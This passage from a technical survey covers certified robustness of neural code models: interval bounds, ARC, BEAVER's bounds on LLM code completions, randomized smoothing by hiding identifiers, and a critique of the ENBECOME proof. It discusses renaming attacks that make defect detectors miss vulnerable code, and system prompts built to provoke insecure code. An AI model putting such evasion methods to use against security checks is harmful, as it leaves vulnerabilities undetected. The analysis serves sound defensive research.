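| Running all three names | 0.70 | Yes | Yes, for the names |

Completeness applies to the region given to the solver. With a threshold of 0.65, a complete solver would correctly report (0.1, 0.5) as a counterexample, even though no actual variant of the program corresponds to that point. A more exact encoding could restrict the input to the three listed points, but the solver would then have more cases to split.

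With n undecided ReLUs, there can be 2ⁿ cases, which is over a trillion for n = 40. Modern solvers use branch and bound, which computes linear bounds first and splits the problem into cases only where those bounds fail, but no known method avoids exponential time in the worst case. *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples* (Carlini, Katz and colleagues, 2017) describes the problem for ReLU networks as NP-complete. Transformers with ReLU layers are at least as hard to verify in general, because setting their attention outputs to zero leaves an ordinary ReLU network.

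Carlini and colleagues used Reluplex, an early complete solver, to compare the smallest misclassifying change that a strong gradient attack found with the smallest that exists. They tested a digit classifier with 72 hidden neurons. Where the solver finished, the attack's changes were about 12% larger than necessary on average, measured by the largest change to any pixel. In many cases, the true minimum was 30% or 40% smaller. The attack was a fairly good guide on average, but its failure to find a misclassifying change within a given distance didn't prove that none existed. For the normally trained network, the solver finished only 38 of 90 searches.

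### From word substitutions to small programs

The closest precedents for verifying code models are two studies of English text, both now mainly of historical interest. Jia and colleagues let an attacker replace every word of a film review with any of a few similar words, which gave the median review 10³¹ variants. For each word position, they enclosed the vectors of the allowed words in a box, then used interval bound propagation (IBP) to propagate the boxes through the classifier.

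The method was almost useless on a normally trained network. A convolutional network had a certificate for 0.1% of reviews, and training on random variants raised that only to 0.3%. Jia and colleagues therefore trained the network to be easy to verify, by minimising

(1 − κ) × ordinary loss + κ × IBP's upper bound on the worst-case loss.

Training gradually increased κ and the size of the boxes. For 74.2% of the reviews, the resulting network was provably correct on every variant, and a genetic-algorithm attack lowered its accuracy only to 75.0%. Certifying 1,000 reviews took 5 seconds, whereas the attack took over three hours. This training lowered ordinary accuracy from 89% to 81%. The network also had to learn word vectors that fit neatly into boxes, because with fixed vectors its certified accuracy never passed 52.2%, barely better than guessing between two labels.

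Substitution keeps the number of words constant, but many edits to code don't. Zhang, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni (2021), in *Certified Robustness to Programmable Transformations in LSTMs*, handle insertions and deletions as well. Their system, ARC, takes the perturbation set as a small program. Each rule has a pattern to match, a set of replacements and a maximum number of uses. The notation comes from *Robustness to Programmable String Transformations via Augmented Abstract Training*, which used it to train models. Two rules for C might look like this:

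```
"; }"        ->  "; ; }"         at most 2 times
"return -1"  ->  "return (-1)"   at most 1 time
```

ARC verifies LSTMs, recurrent networks that process text from left to right and store information about it in a state vector. Variants that begin with the same words share the same state up to that point, so ARC computes it once. It keeps one box around all the possible states for each combination of position in the original, position in the variant and count of rules already used. To extend a box by one step, ARC computes the results of leaving the next word unchanged and of applying each rule that matches there, then joins them. If the rules stay fixed, the running time grows in proportion to the length of the text. Joining loses precision because the resulting box can include states that no variant can reach. For example, the smallest box that covers both [1, 2] and [10, 12] is [1,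 12], which also includes the unreachable values between 2 and 10.

On a sentiment task, Zhang and colleagues allowed up to two duplicated words and two synonyms. The resulting sets of variants were small enough to check exhaustively, which gives an exact figure for comparison.

| LSTM training | Ordinary accuracy | Correct on all variants | Certified by ARC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 84.6% | 55.1% | 0.5% |
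| With ARC | 80.2% | 64.0% | 55.4% |

The normal network was robust on more than half of the sentences, but ARC could prove this for almost none of them. Interval methods would probably give similar results on an existing code model. Its owner would learn little about the model from a failed certificate and would have to retrain it to get useful ones. ARC still certified 41.7% of sentences for the ARC-trained network when each rule could be used up to five times, which gave sets of about 10¹⁰ variants.

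ARC also works on networks that read trees, which matters for code because many code models read syntax trees. Its certificates were weaker there. On a five-label task with the same two edits, a tree network classified 46.1% of the original sentences correctly. It classified every variant correctly for 37.6% of sentences, and ARC certified this for 17.1%.

No later work appears to certify models of source code deterministically. *Enhancing and Reporting Robustness Boundary of Neural Code Models* (2026) certifies robustness up to a certain number of renamed identifiers, but it uses sampling.

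### One name in many places

Neither text method can express variable renaming, which has to change every occurrence of a name in the same way. In a film review, by contrast, an attacker may change "movie" to "film" in one sentence and leave it elsewhere. The three parameters of `get_byte` occur seven times in total. With 10,000 candidate names, there are 10²⁸ ways to fill the seven places separately, but only about 10¹² of them, or one in 10¹⁶, are consistent renamings.

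A certificate for the larger set would still be sound, since it includes all the proper renamings. But a good detector shouldn't get one. If `len` and `idx` are both on the list of candidate names, filling the places separately can turn the patched function Q into this:

```c
int get_byte(const unsigned char *buf, size_t len, size_t idx) {
    if (len >= idx) return -1;
    return buf[idx];
}
```

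The function compiles, rejects every valid position and reads outside the buffer whenever `idx` is greater than `len`. A detector that passes Q on the whole set must pass this version too. Training a model for such certificates would teach it to ignore which variable the code compares with which. Giving each parameter a separate list of names prevents this mix-up, but most programs in the set would then refer to undeclared variables.

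Intervals have the same problem inside the network. Suppose a score is v − v, where v depends on a variable's name and lies between −1 and 1. The true score is always 0, but IBP treats the two copies as independent and returns the range from −2 to 2. Similarly, if two occurrences of a name always receive equal attention scores, each gets a weight of exactly 0.5. If IBP has only the bounds −1 and 1 for both scores, it puts each weight anywhere from 0.12 to 0.88. A model must compare occurrences in this way to track where a variable is used, so IBP is least precise in the part of the computation that matters for semantics.

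Zonotopes and linear bounds can do better by using the same noise terms for every occurrence of a name, so that the two copies of v cancel exactly. The link between occurrences weakens as the values pass through nonlinear layers, because each approximation adds its own error. *A Survey of Adversarial Defences and Robustness in NLP* (2022) lists dependencies across positions among the difficulties of verifying transformers.

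### Names of different lengths

Most code models split text into tokens, and a tokenizer may treat `idx` as one token but split `bufferPosition` into several. Replacing one name with the other then shifts every later token. If names can take from one to four tokens, the seven occurrences in `get_byte` can push its final brace up to 21 positions to the right. A box for one late position would have to cover every token that could land there, such as a bracket, an operator or part of a name, which usually makes it too large for verification to prove anything.

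One remedy is to make a separate certificate for each pattern of lengths. Three parameters with four possible lengths each give 4³ = 64 patterns, which is manageable, but ten variables give about a million. ARC handles changing lengths in an LSTM by sharing prefixes, but this doesn't carry over directly to transformers, where each token's representation may depend on the whole text. Verifiers unroll LSTMs into one layer per step, and *STR-Cert* (2024), a study of networks that read text in images, notes that the loss of precision compounds as the text gets longer. A function can easily run to several hundred tokens.

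*Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance* (2025) measures changes to text by the number of characters inserted, deleted or replaced. This measure allows the text's length to vary, but it suits typing errors better than renaming. Changing `idx` to `position` in three places takes 21 edits, seven in each place, so a certificate for a few edits wouldn't cover it.

Structural rewrites also change the order of the tokens, and a simple text pattern may not be enough to define them. For example, a text pattern that replaces `b < c` with `c > b` would turn `a + b < c` into `a + c > b`, which is a different condition, so the rule has to match complete operands in the syntax tree. For a model that reads trees or graphs, some rewrites, such as loop unrolling, which copies a whole subtree, also change how the input's parts connect. The verifier then has to handle a differently shaped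 computation for each variant. Rules for trees can describe local edits of this kind, but the verifier can prove less as it merges more shapes into one box.

### Sizes in 2025 and 2026

Carlini and colleagues reported in 2017 that complete verification could handle networks of only a few hundred neurons. Sound but incomplete methods now handle far larger ones. Singh and colleagues ran DeepPoly on VGG-16, an image classifier with 13.6 million neurons, while the earlier implementations they tested could finish on networks of up to about 968,000 neurons. A program that finishes has computed valid bounds, but those bounds may still be too loose to certify anything.

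The annual competition for verifiers, VNN-COMP, gives a broader picture. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, report 8 teams and 25 benchmarks. A year later, as Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, there were 13 tools and 30 benchmarks. These are some of the networks in the 2026 competition:

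| Benchmark | Parameters | Numbers that can vary in the input |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, image classifier | 138 million | 150,000 |
| Image generators, including a vision transformer | 500,000 to 68 million | 5 |
| Malware classifiers | 102,000 to 1.5 million | 4,000 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 |
| Sentence classifier | 4,000 | 30 |

The table lists the problems the organisers set, and a tool may have run out of time on any of them. Parameter count alone is a poor measure of difficulty. The generators can be large because only five input numbers vary, and VGG-16 has no attention layers. The vision transformers are a more useful comparison for code models. CodeBERT, a small model by current standards, has about 125 million parameters, over 1,600 times as many as the largest vision transformer in the table. It turns 512 tokens into about 393,000 input numbers. The malware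 classifiers are closest to code in subject, but they are small convolutional and fully connected networks.

Even a finished proof depends on the verifier being correct. Many tools reason about exact real numbers, while the deployed network rounds every result, so a score very close to the threshold can fall on the other side. PyRAT, which came third in the 2026 competition, accounts for rounding when it runs on an ordinary processor. The verifier may also contain bugs. The competition deducts 150 points for a wrong answer and awards 10 for a right one, and one benchmark specifically tests soundness. The developers of vibecheck, the runner-up, created it in two months with Claude Code, a coding agent. Its high place suggests that it gave few wrong answers in the competition's tests, but nobody has proved the tool correct.

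### BEAVER: every answer to one prompt

*BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) computes deterministic bounds on the probability that a language model's response to a single prompt passes a given check, for models with 4 to 70 billion parameters. Because it covers one prompt rather than a region of inputs, it can run the network normally, without approximating its layers.

A language model gives a probability for every possible next token, and the probability of a whole response is the product of these. BEAVER builds a tree of possible responses. At each step it takes the most probable unfinished branch, runs the model once and adds a branch for every possible next token. When a response is complete, the check accepts or rejects it. At any moment,

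lower bound = total probability of accepted responses,
upper bound = 1 − total probability of rejected responses.

Suppose a model has to complete `if (idx` in `get_byte`, and the check accepts only a correct bounds test. For simplicity, the rest of the line after the operator counts as one token. The model gives `>=` a probability of 70%, `>` 20% and everything else 10%. After `>=`, it gives `len) return -1;` a probability of 90%, so BEAVER accepts a completion whose total probability is 63%. After `>`, it gives the same continuation a probability of 80%, so BEAVER rejects a completion whose total probability is 16%. After these three runs of the model, the probability of a correct test provably lies between 63% and 84%, and further runs can only narrow the range.

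Wadhwa and colleagues used the verifier BEAVER to test five open models on 300 prompts that asked for the next line of a C or C++ file, combined with system prompts designed to provoke insecure code. They called a prompt risky if the model provably had more than a 10% chance of writing a line that a rule-based detector rejects. For Llama-3.3-70B, BEAVER found 155 risky prompts and 25 safe ones, and left 120 undecided. With the same limit on computation, a verifier that sampled complete responses found only 130 risky prompts. BEAVER took about two minutes per prompt.

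The guarantee depends on the detector, which matches code patterns and can miss a vulnerability. It covers responses of up to 32 tokens, sampled at temperature 1 (directly from the model's probabilities). Longer responses soon produce too many branches, so for two reasoning models, Wadhwa and colleagues sampled the reasoning and verified only the answer that followed. When the code drafted in the reasoning passed the detector, the final answer was still provably risky in 22% of cases for one model and 49% for the other.

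BEAVER can make a robustness test of a language model more exact by bounding the probability of an answer. As noted earlier, a single changed answer from a randomised model is weak evidence. BEAVER might show instead that the model flags P with a probability between 80% and 85%. If the range for the renamed P′ is 30% to 35%, the two probabilities are proven to differ. If it is 78% to 86%, they differ by at most 7 points. For a one-token answer such as "yes" or "no", a single run of the model gives the probabilities directly.

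A guarantee over all equivalent programs needs the same statement for every prompt in a set:

for every P′ ∈ S(P), Pr[M flags P′] ≥ 0.9.

BEAVER establishes this for one P′ at a time. Running many prompts in parallel, Wadhwa and colleagues verified 300 in under 25 minutes, about 5 seconds each. At that rate, the 10¹² renamings of `get_byte` would take nearly 160,000 years. For larger sets of prompts, they drew a random sample and computed a Clopper–Pearson interval, which Lumos also offers. They state with 95% confidence that at least 46% of the adversarial coding prompts in their distribution are risky for Llama-3.3-70B. This claim about the whole distribution is statistical, although the bounds for each sampled prompt are deterministic.

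## Certificates from randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing can cover a huge set of program variants without analysing a network's layers, because it certifies a different model, called the smoothed model. This model runs the original network, or base model, on many randomly edited copies of a program and returns the majority answer. If an attacker's changes affect only a few copies, they can change only a few votes. *Position* (2025), a paper on the limits of certified robustness, explains that the certificate applies to the smoothed model.

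For images, the random edit usually adds a little noise to every pixel. Names can't be changed by small amounts in the same way, since nothing lies between `idx` and `pos`. The simplest random edit for code is to hide some of the names.

### Hiding names at random

This copy of the faulty `get_byte` keeps one parameter name and replaces the other two with numbered placeholders:

```c
int get_byte(const unsigned char *v1, size_t v2, size_t idx) {
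    if (idx > v2) return -1;
    return v1[idx];
}
```

If an attacker renames `buf` to `harmless_data`, the copy that shows only `idx` doesn't change, so a deterministic base model gives it the same label. The attacker can influence only the copies that show the new name.

When each copy shows only one name, `get_byte` has three copies. If the base model flags all three, renaming one parameter can change at most one vote, so the smoothed model still flags the function by at least two votes to one. These three runs prove that the smoothed model's answer for `get_byte` is robust to renaming any single parameter. The exhaustive test described earlier needs about 30,000 runs to check single-parameter renamings, and it covers only the 10,000 names on its list.

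Hiding names also avoids two problems that make renaming hard for network verifiers. Each identifier counts as one item however often it occurs, and a placeholder has the same length whatever name it replaces. The placeholders need numbers for sensitivity, because if every hidden name became the same symbol, the model couldn't distinguish `idx > len` from `len > idx` with both names hidden.

### How far the vote can fall

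The general bound follows from a counting argument. A program has h identifiers, and each random copy shows k of them, chosen uniformly at random. An attacker changes r identifiers. Let p be the probability that the base model gives label c to a random copy of the original program, and p′ the same probability for the attacked program.

1. A copy shows none of the changed names if all k visible names come from the h − r unchanged ones. The probability of this is C(h − r, k) / C(h, k).
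2. The probability that at least one changed name is visible is therefore D = 1 − C(h − r, k) / C(h, k).
3. Split p into two parts: the probability of label c with no changed name visible, and the probability of label c with at least one visible. Split p′ in the same way.
4. The first parts of p and p′ are equal, because the copies are identical when every changed name is hidden.
5. So p can exceed p′ by at most its own second part, which is no larger than D.

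This gives p′ ≥ p − D. If p − D is above one half, label c keeps its majority on every variant with up to r changed names.

For example, let h = 8, k = 1 and r = 3. Then D = 1 − 5/8 = 0.375, and p has to be above 0.875. The next table gives D for other choices with eight identifiers.

| Names visible | 1 changed | 2 changed | 3 changed | 4 changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.125 | 0.250 | 0.375 | 0.500 |
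| 2 | 0.250 | 0.464 | 0.643 | 0.786 |
| 4 | 0.500 | 0.786 | 0.929 | 0.986 |

Even a unanimous vote gives no certificate once D reaches 0.5, so showing half of the names rules out a guarantee against even one changed name. The formula doesn't depend on the new names, so a certificate holds whichever names the attacker chooses. With a list of 10,000 names, a radius of three covers about 56 trillion variants of a program with eight identifiers.

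Hiding more names increases the possible radius but leaves the base model less information. Zeng, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Certified Robustness to Text Adversarial Attacks by Randomized [MASK]*, measured the effect on accuracy for English text, where their method hides whole words. Their classifier of news topics was 96.2% accurate with 40% of the words hidden and 91.1% accurate with 90% hidden. A sentiment classifier fell from 92.4% with 30% hidden to 49.6% with 90% hidden, which is no better than guessing, because a review's sentiment often depends on one or two words. Accuracy should fall less on semantic tasks for code, since the behaviour of `get_byte` doesn't depend on its parameter names. If a copy shows no names at all, D is zero and the model is exactly invariant to renaming. A later section covers this design.

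### From a sample of votes to a radius

For a long program, nobody can run the base model on every possible copy, so p has to come from a sample. Huang, Marchant and colleagues (2023), in *RS-Del*, describe the usual procedure for a malware detector that reads binary programs. Their random edit deletes bytes, but the statistics are the same:

1. Classify one batch of random copies and take the label with the most votes.
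2. Classify a fresh batch and compute a Clopper–Pearson lower bound on that label's probability.
3. Put the lower bound in place of p and find the largest certified radius. If the bound is too low even for a radius of zero, abstain.

The second batch has to be fresh because reusing the first would overstate the support for a label that won the first vote partly by luck.

If 100 copies all get the same label, the lower bound on p at 99.9% confidence is 0.933. With eight identifiers, the certified radius is then 3 if each copy shows one name, 1 if it shows two, and 0 if it shows four.

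Short functions don't need sampling. A function with eight identifiers has 8 copies when one name is visible, and at most 70 for any k. Running the model on all of them takes less work than 100 random draws and gives p exactly, so the certificate is absolute if the base model is deterministic. A function with 40 identifiers, four of them visible, has 91,390 copies, so sampling is more practical.

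The certificate applies to an ideal vote over all copies, but a deployed system may count only 100. If an attack lowers p′ to 0.51, the certified label still wins the ideal vote but loses a vote of 100 random copies about 38% of the time. The deployed system should abstain when the vote is close, or the certificate should require p′ to stay above a threshold higher than one half.

Most base models also need special training. Huang and colleagues say smoothing generally works poorly with conventionally trained classifiers, so they trained theirs on randomly shortened programs.

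### ENBECOME

ENBECOME, the method mentioned in the previous section that uses sampling to certify robustness to renamed identifiers, dates from March 2026. Its developers describe it as the first to provide certified robustness for neural code models. That may be true for source code, but three years earlier Huang and colleagues had certificates for a malware detector that reads binary code.

ENBECOME needs no retraining and no access to the model's weights. It makes 100 copies of a program, applies random character edits to identifiers in each copy, and takes a majority vote. From the votes it computes a lower bound p_L and an upper bound p_U on the probability of the correct label. Two theorems then turn these bounds into a radius. Theorem 1 states that

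p − p′ ≤ D × p_U,

and Theorem 2 concludes that the label can't change, with 99.9% confidence, if

p_L − D × p_U > 0.5.

The developers report an average radius of 1.63 identifiers for defect detection, but the theorems don't support that figure. Nobody appears to have published a critique of the proof, and the developers don't appear to have published a correction or reply. The objections below are original analysis, except for Huang and colleagues' criterion for random edits. They all rest on short calculations that a reader can repeat.

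### Multiplying two probabilities

Like the derivation above, ENBECOME's proof arrives at the probability that a copy both gets label c and shows a changed name. It then replaces this with the product of the two separate probabilities, p and D. That step is correct if the two events are independent, but an attacker can choose names that make them dependent.

Suppose a function has seven identifiers, and each of its seven copies shows only one of their names. The base model flags the five copies that show names 1 to 5 and passes the other two, so p is 5/7 and the smoothed model flags the function. The attacker then replaces names 1 and 2 with names that make the base model pass any copy that shows either one. The base model now flags only three of the seven copies, so the smoothed model passes the function.

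Theorem 1 rules this out. Here D is 2/7, and the theorem's lower bound on p′ is 5/7 − 2/7 × 5/7 = 25/49, or about 0.51. With enough samples, ENBECOME would certify two changes. The bound p − D gives 3/7, which equals the share of flags that remain. Since an attack can reach this bound, no method that uses only p, h, k and r can guarantee more in this case.

The error also matters when p is high. Suppose sampling shows that p lies between 0.85 and 0.90 for a program with eight identifiers and one visible name.

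| Names changed | D | With the product | Without the product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.125 | 0.738 | 0.725 |
| 2 | 0.250 | 0.625 | 0.600 |
| 3 | 0.375 | 0.513 | 0.475 |
| 4 | 0.500 | 0.400 | 0.350 |

The last two columns give the guaranteed share of votes after the attack. Three changes pass the threshold of 0.5 with the product, but only two do without it.

ENBECOME's proof closely follows the one by Zeng and colleagues, who avoided this mistake in their theorem but made it when applying the theorem. They define β as the probability of label c given that at least one changed word is visible. The joint probability is then exactly βD, and their theorem, p − p′ ≤ βD, is correct. However, β depends on which words the attacker changes, which the defender doesn't know in advance.

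To estimate β, Zeng and colleagues drew 200 random sets of changed words for each text, with 10,000 random maskings for each set. The average β was so close to p that they then used p in its place. But this average equals p for every classifier, including very fragile ones. If the changed words are random, every possible set of visible words is equally likely to include one of them, so whether a copy shows a changed word is unrelated to its label. An attacker chooses the words deliberately. In the example with seven identifiers, β averages 5/7 over all 21 pairs of names, but it is 1 for the pair the attacker picked.

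Zeng and colleagues wanted a smaller β because they observed that an adversarial text often stops working when some of its changed words are hidden. That may well be true of existing attacks, but a certificate also has to cover attacks that succeed with only one changed word visible.

Setting β to 1 gives the bound p − D, which Levine and Feizi used for images in 2020. For a news item of 44 words with four visible, the test with the product allows five changed words if p is above 0.83, while the sound bound requires p to be above 0.89.

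*MaskPure* (Gietz and Kalita, 2024) uses the same theorem. It hides words at random and fills the gaps with the language model BERT, so that an ordinary classifier can read the result without training on texts with missing words. The theorem still applies because identical masked texts produce identical refilled texts. Gietz and Kalita assume deterministic refilling to guarantee this, but random refilling would also work if it depended only on the visible words. *MaskPure* also approximates β by p, so its certificates have the same gap.

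ENBECOME uses the upper bound on p instead of an estimate, which is slightly more cautious but doesn't solve the problem. *RobustMask* (2025), which applies random masking to search rankings, also multiplies by an average, here the average relevance score of the masked texts. An attacker who picks the most influential words could again do more damage than the average suggests.

### Traces of the old names

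Correcting the product alone would not repair ENBECOME, because step 4 of the derivation requires copies of the original program that are identical to copies of the attacked one. Unlike a placeholder, which removes the old name completely, a character edit leaves most of it in place. If the random edit replaces one character, `buf` might become `bux` and `harmless_data` might become `harmless_dota`, so no copy of the original program matches any copy of the attacked one.

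The bound in Theorem 1 can fail. Suppose the base model flags every function unless some identifier has more than ten characters. For a function with eight short names, the model flags every copy, so p is 1. After an attacker renames one variable to `harmless_data`, every copy contains a long name, even if the random edit has changed it, so p′ is 0. With one name left unedited, the lower bound on p′ from Theorem 1 is 0.875.

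Huang and colleagues explain that the random edit used in smoothing only has to produce statistically close distributions of copies for any two inputs that are close to each other. The edit doesn't have to resemble the attack. They use only deletions, yet their certificates also cover inserted and substituted bytes. Hiding names meets the requirement because the distributions for two programs differ only when a changed name is visible. Light character edits don't, because the base model can still distinguish the two programs in every copy.

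One of ENBECOME's experiments gives some evidence of such traces. When it edited every identifier, attacks that rename variables still succeeded 9.1% of the time. If the edits had completely hidden the names, the smoothed model could not have distinguished the original program from the attacked one. The evidence is inconclusive because close votes and programs that the model already misclassified could explain some of these cases.

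An easy fix is to replace the old name with a placeholder or a fresh random name that doesn't depend on it. The program that picks fresh names may use the visible names to avoid clashes, but it must not use the hidden ones. Fresh names make the copies look like ordinary code, much as in MaskPure, so the base model might not need retraining.

### Edited or untouched names

The formula for D also requires k to be the number of identifiers that the method retains. ENBECOME's description first defines the random set as the identifiers to perturb, but its proof uses the same set as the identifiers to retain. The two definitions give different values of k unless the method perturbs exactly half of the identifiers.

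With eight identifiers and one edited name, putting k = 1 into the formula gives D = 0.375 for three changed names. But each copy leaves seven names visible, so at least two of the three changed names always show, and the correct value of D is 1. Using k = 1 would therefore certify robustness to an attack that affects every vote. If the method instead edits seven names and leaves one, k = 1 is correct. Readers can't interpret the reported radii without knowing whether k was set to the number of names edited or the number left unedited.

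### The last value that passes

ENBECOME's algorithm starts with r = 0, raises r by one until the condition fails, and returns the first value that fails. In the example with p between 0.85 and 0.90, it returns four, although the last value that meets its condition is three and the sound radius is two.

The description of the algorithm accounts for this by guaranteeing an unchanged label only for fewer than r changes. But the summary of the results does not account for it, and states that changes to "no more than 1.63 identifiers" are provably ineffective. Even if the theorems were correct, subtracting one from every nonzero radius could lower that average to as little as 0.63.

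Zeng and colleagues use the same loop, and their published results confirm that it gives radii that are too large. They report a median radius of one word for news items with 40% of the words hidden. At that setting, a single changed word is visible with a probability of about 0.6. Even if p were 1, the guaranteed share of votes would be only 0.4, so no text could be certified against a single changed word. Gietz and Kalita's certificates have a median radius of one with just 10% of the words hidden, where the guaranteed share can't exceed about 0.1.

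### What a repaired certificate would cover

A sound version of ENBECOME would hide names completely, set k to the number of names left visible, require p_L − D > 0.5, and report the last r that passes. It wouldn't need an upper bound on p, so it would also avoid a smaller error in ENBECOME, which computes p_U slightly too low because it uses the parameters for the lower Clopper–Pearson bound.

For `get_byte` or any other function P, the repaired certificate would give 99.9% confidence that the majority vote over all copies of P that show k names gives the same label for every variant of P in which at most r identifiers are consistently renamed.

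The guarantee covers only renaming. If an attacker adds a line of dead code, the line appears in every copy, however many names the method hides, so D is 1. One could extend the method to delete random statements as well, but deleting a bounds check changes what the program does, and a good base model should then change its answer.

The certificate also holds only for the smoothed model. The base model may still change its label when somebody renames a single variable, so a company that certifies the smoothed model but deploys the base model to save computing time has no guarantee.

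The confidence level applies to each program separately. If a tester certifies 1,000 programs at 99.9% confidence, an average of at most one lower bound on p will be too high. Zeng and colleagues used 95% confidence and 1,000 texts per dataset, so an average of up to 50 bounds per dataset could be too high. A certificate can still be correct when its bound is too high, because the true value of p may be large enough to support it.

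A model that flags every function is invariant, so it gets the largest radius that h and k allow. Zeng and colleagues count a text as certified only if the smoothed model also labels it correctly, so such a model can get a perfect score only if every function in the test set is vulnerable. The test set for a defect detector should therefore also contain patched versions of the vulnerable functions.

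## The gap between certified and measured robustness

For one model and one perturbation set, three accuracies always come in the same order:

certified accuracy ≤ worst-case accuracy ≤ accuracy under attack.

Worst-case accuracy is the share of test programs for which the model answers correctly on every variant in S(P). An attack tries only some of the variants, so it can miss failures and overestimate worst-case accuracy. Certified accuracy is the share of programs with both a correct answer and a certificate. It can underestimate worst-case accuracy because a sound method may fail to certify a robust program. It can overestimate worst-case accuracy only by chance, when the certificates have a stated error probability.

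Worst-case accuracy usually can't be computed exactly, but it must lie between certified accuracy and accuracy under attack. The film-review classifier that Jia and colleagues trained for verification had a certified accuracy of 74.2% and an accuracy of 75.0% under attack, so its worst-case accuracy is known to within a percentage point. A wide gap is harder to interpret. If a detector has a certified accuracy of 30% and an accuracy of 70% under attack, the 40-point gap may consist of failures that the attack missed, robust programs that the method couldn't certify, or both.

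### Why smoothing certifies too little

Network verifiers lose precision as they pass bounds from layer to layer, while smoothing gives loose bounds because it uses only the base model's votes. *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing* (Delattre, Wu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the radius within which a prediction actually holds from the radius that smoothing can certify. It computes the certifiable radius by replacing the base model with the worst function that would give the same average vote on the original input.

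If a function has eight identifiers and the base model ignores names, no renaming can change the answer, so the true radius is eight. When each copy of the function shows one name, all eight copies get the same label, but the sound bound from the previous section certifies a radius of only three. Another base model with the same unanimous vote might change its answer whenever it saw a new name, and there is no way to tell the two models apart from their votes alone.

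The radius also depends on the share of votes the smoothed model needs to flag a function. If any share above 10% is enough, the same unanimous vote gives a radius of seven. This lower threshold causes more false alarms, because a few mistaken votes are enough to flag a harmless function. Delattre and colleagues use a low threshold to certify "unsafe" answers from a content filter. Radii from detectors with different thresholds are not directly comparable.

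### ENBECOME's attack results and its radius

*Enhancing and Reporting Robustness Boundary of Neural Code Models* reports both certified and measured robustness for ENBECOME, the smoothing method that randomly edits identifiers. The attacks MHM and ALERT rename identifiers, while CODA changes the structure of the code. The table shows how often each attack succeeded against CodeBERT, with and without ENBECOME.

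| Task | Attack | Success without ENBECOME | Success with ENBECOME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defect detection | MHM | 36.12% | 8.80% |
| Defect detection | ALERT | 46.80% | 8.74% |
| Defect detection | CODA | 44.39% | 11.70% |
| Defect detection | Average | 42.43% | 9.74% |
| Clone detection | MHM | 8.71% | 0.95% |
| Clone detection | ALERT | 17.73% | 1.36% |
| Clone detection | CODA | 38.10% | 1.68% |
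| Clone detection | Average | 21.51% | 1.33% |

The defence did not reduce accuracy on these tasks. The abstract mentions a drop of 0.29% in defect detection, but the results show a rise from 61.86% to 62.15%. The average certified radius is 1.63 out of 6.55 identifiers for defect detection and 2.39 out of 8.20 for clone detection.

Even if one accepts these radii, whose derivation the previous section disputes, they can't be placed in the ordering with the attack results. A radius of one or two covers variants with at most one or two renamed identifiers, and the paper describes no such limit on the attacks. An attack that renames five identifiers can succeed without contradicting the certificate or fail without showing that the certificate was too cautious.

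The certificate covers only renaming, so CODA's variants lie outside it at any radius. Yet ENBECOME cut CODA's success in clone detection from 38.10% to 1.68%, the largest proportional fall in the table. This is probably because the attack finds a variant that the model only just misclassifies, so random changes to the names restore the correct prediction in most copies. The certificate gives no protection against an attacker who looks for a structural rewrite that the model misclassifies whatever the names are.

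The results also cover two models, with the 42.43% describing the base model and the 9.74% and the radius describing the smoothed one. A determined attacker would search for variants that change the smoothed model's majority vote, but the paper doesn't make clear whether its attacks did this or reused variants built against the base model. If they reused variants, an attack on the vote could succeed far more than 9.74% of the time.

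It is also unclear which functions the average certified radius of 1.63 covers. ENBECOME abstains from certifying a program when the majority vote is wrong, and the paper doesn't specify whether an abstention counts as a radius of zero. If abstentions are left out, the average covers only the 62% of functions with a correct answer, and the average over all functions is about 1.0. The paper also reports a normalised radius of 29% for defect detection, although 1.63 is only 25% of the average of 6.55 names per function. The 29% is an average of each function's own percentage, so one safe name out of two raises it far more than one out of ten.

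A fair test would attack the smoothed model by renaming at most one identifier. It would then compare the resulting accuracy with the share of functions that have both a correct answer and a sound radius of at least one. For a function with eight identifiers and 10,000 candidate names, the attack could try all of the roughly 80,000 variants. At ENBECOME's reported 0.724 seconds per vote, that would take about 16 hours, plus the time to make the copies.

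CodeBERT dates from 2020, and the newest of the five models tested, StarCoder and CodeLlama, date from 2023, so these results provide little evidence about current LLMs. StarCoder and CodeLlama were also about as accurate as guessing, scoring 50.14% and 48.16% on a yes-or-no defect detection task. StarCoder still received an average radius of 1.74, higher than CodeBERT's 1.63 in the main experiment, so a larger radius doesn't indicate a better detector.

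Comparisons between certificates and attacks can be equally confusing for English text. *CluCERT* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) certifies ChatGPT-3.5's sentiment classifications against an average of 1.58 changed words, but tests attacks on a different model, Vicuna, where one attack succeeds 41.3% of the time. It also computes the radius after a language model has removed the less important words from the text. An attacker changes the full text, and a single new word might alter which other words the language model removes.

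### Deleting 99.5% of a program

The malware detector RS-Del, which Huang and colleagues built in 2023, shows how the size of a certificate depends on the smoothing method. The base model is MalConv, a network that reads the raw bytes of a Windows program. In each copy of a program, RS-Del deletes each byte with probability q. If an attacker overwrites r bytes, a copy is unaffected when all r of them happen to be deleted, which has probability qʳ. The guaranteed share of votes is therefore

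p − (1 − qʳ).

In the proof, r edits do the most damage when they are all overwrites, so the same bound covers insertions and deletions. Even a unanimous vote gives no certificate once qʳ falls below one half, which limits the radius. The last column below is calculated from this formula, and the others are Huang and colleagues' reported results for one of their two datasets.

| Bytes deleted | Accuracy | Median certified radius | Highest possible radius |
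|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.9% | – | – |
| 90% | 97.1% | 6 bytes | 6 bytes |
| 97% | 97.4% | 22 bytes | 22 bytes |
| 99% | 98.1% | 68 bytes | 68 bytes |
| 99.5% | 96.5% | 137 bytes | 138 bytes |
| 99.9% | 83.7% | 688 bytes | 692 bytes |

The median radius is at or just below the ceiling at every setting. For a typical file, the deletion rate limits the radius, and a better detector could hardly increase it. On the second dataset, deleting 99% of the bytes lowered accuracy from 98.9% to 86.9%. This detector has the same median radius as its counterpart on the first dataset, 68 bytes, but is 11 points less accurate.

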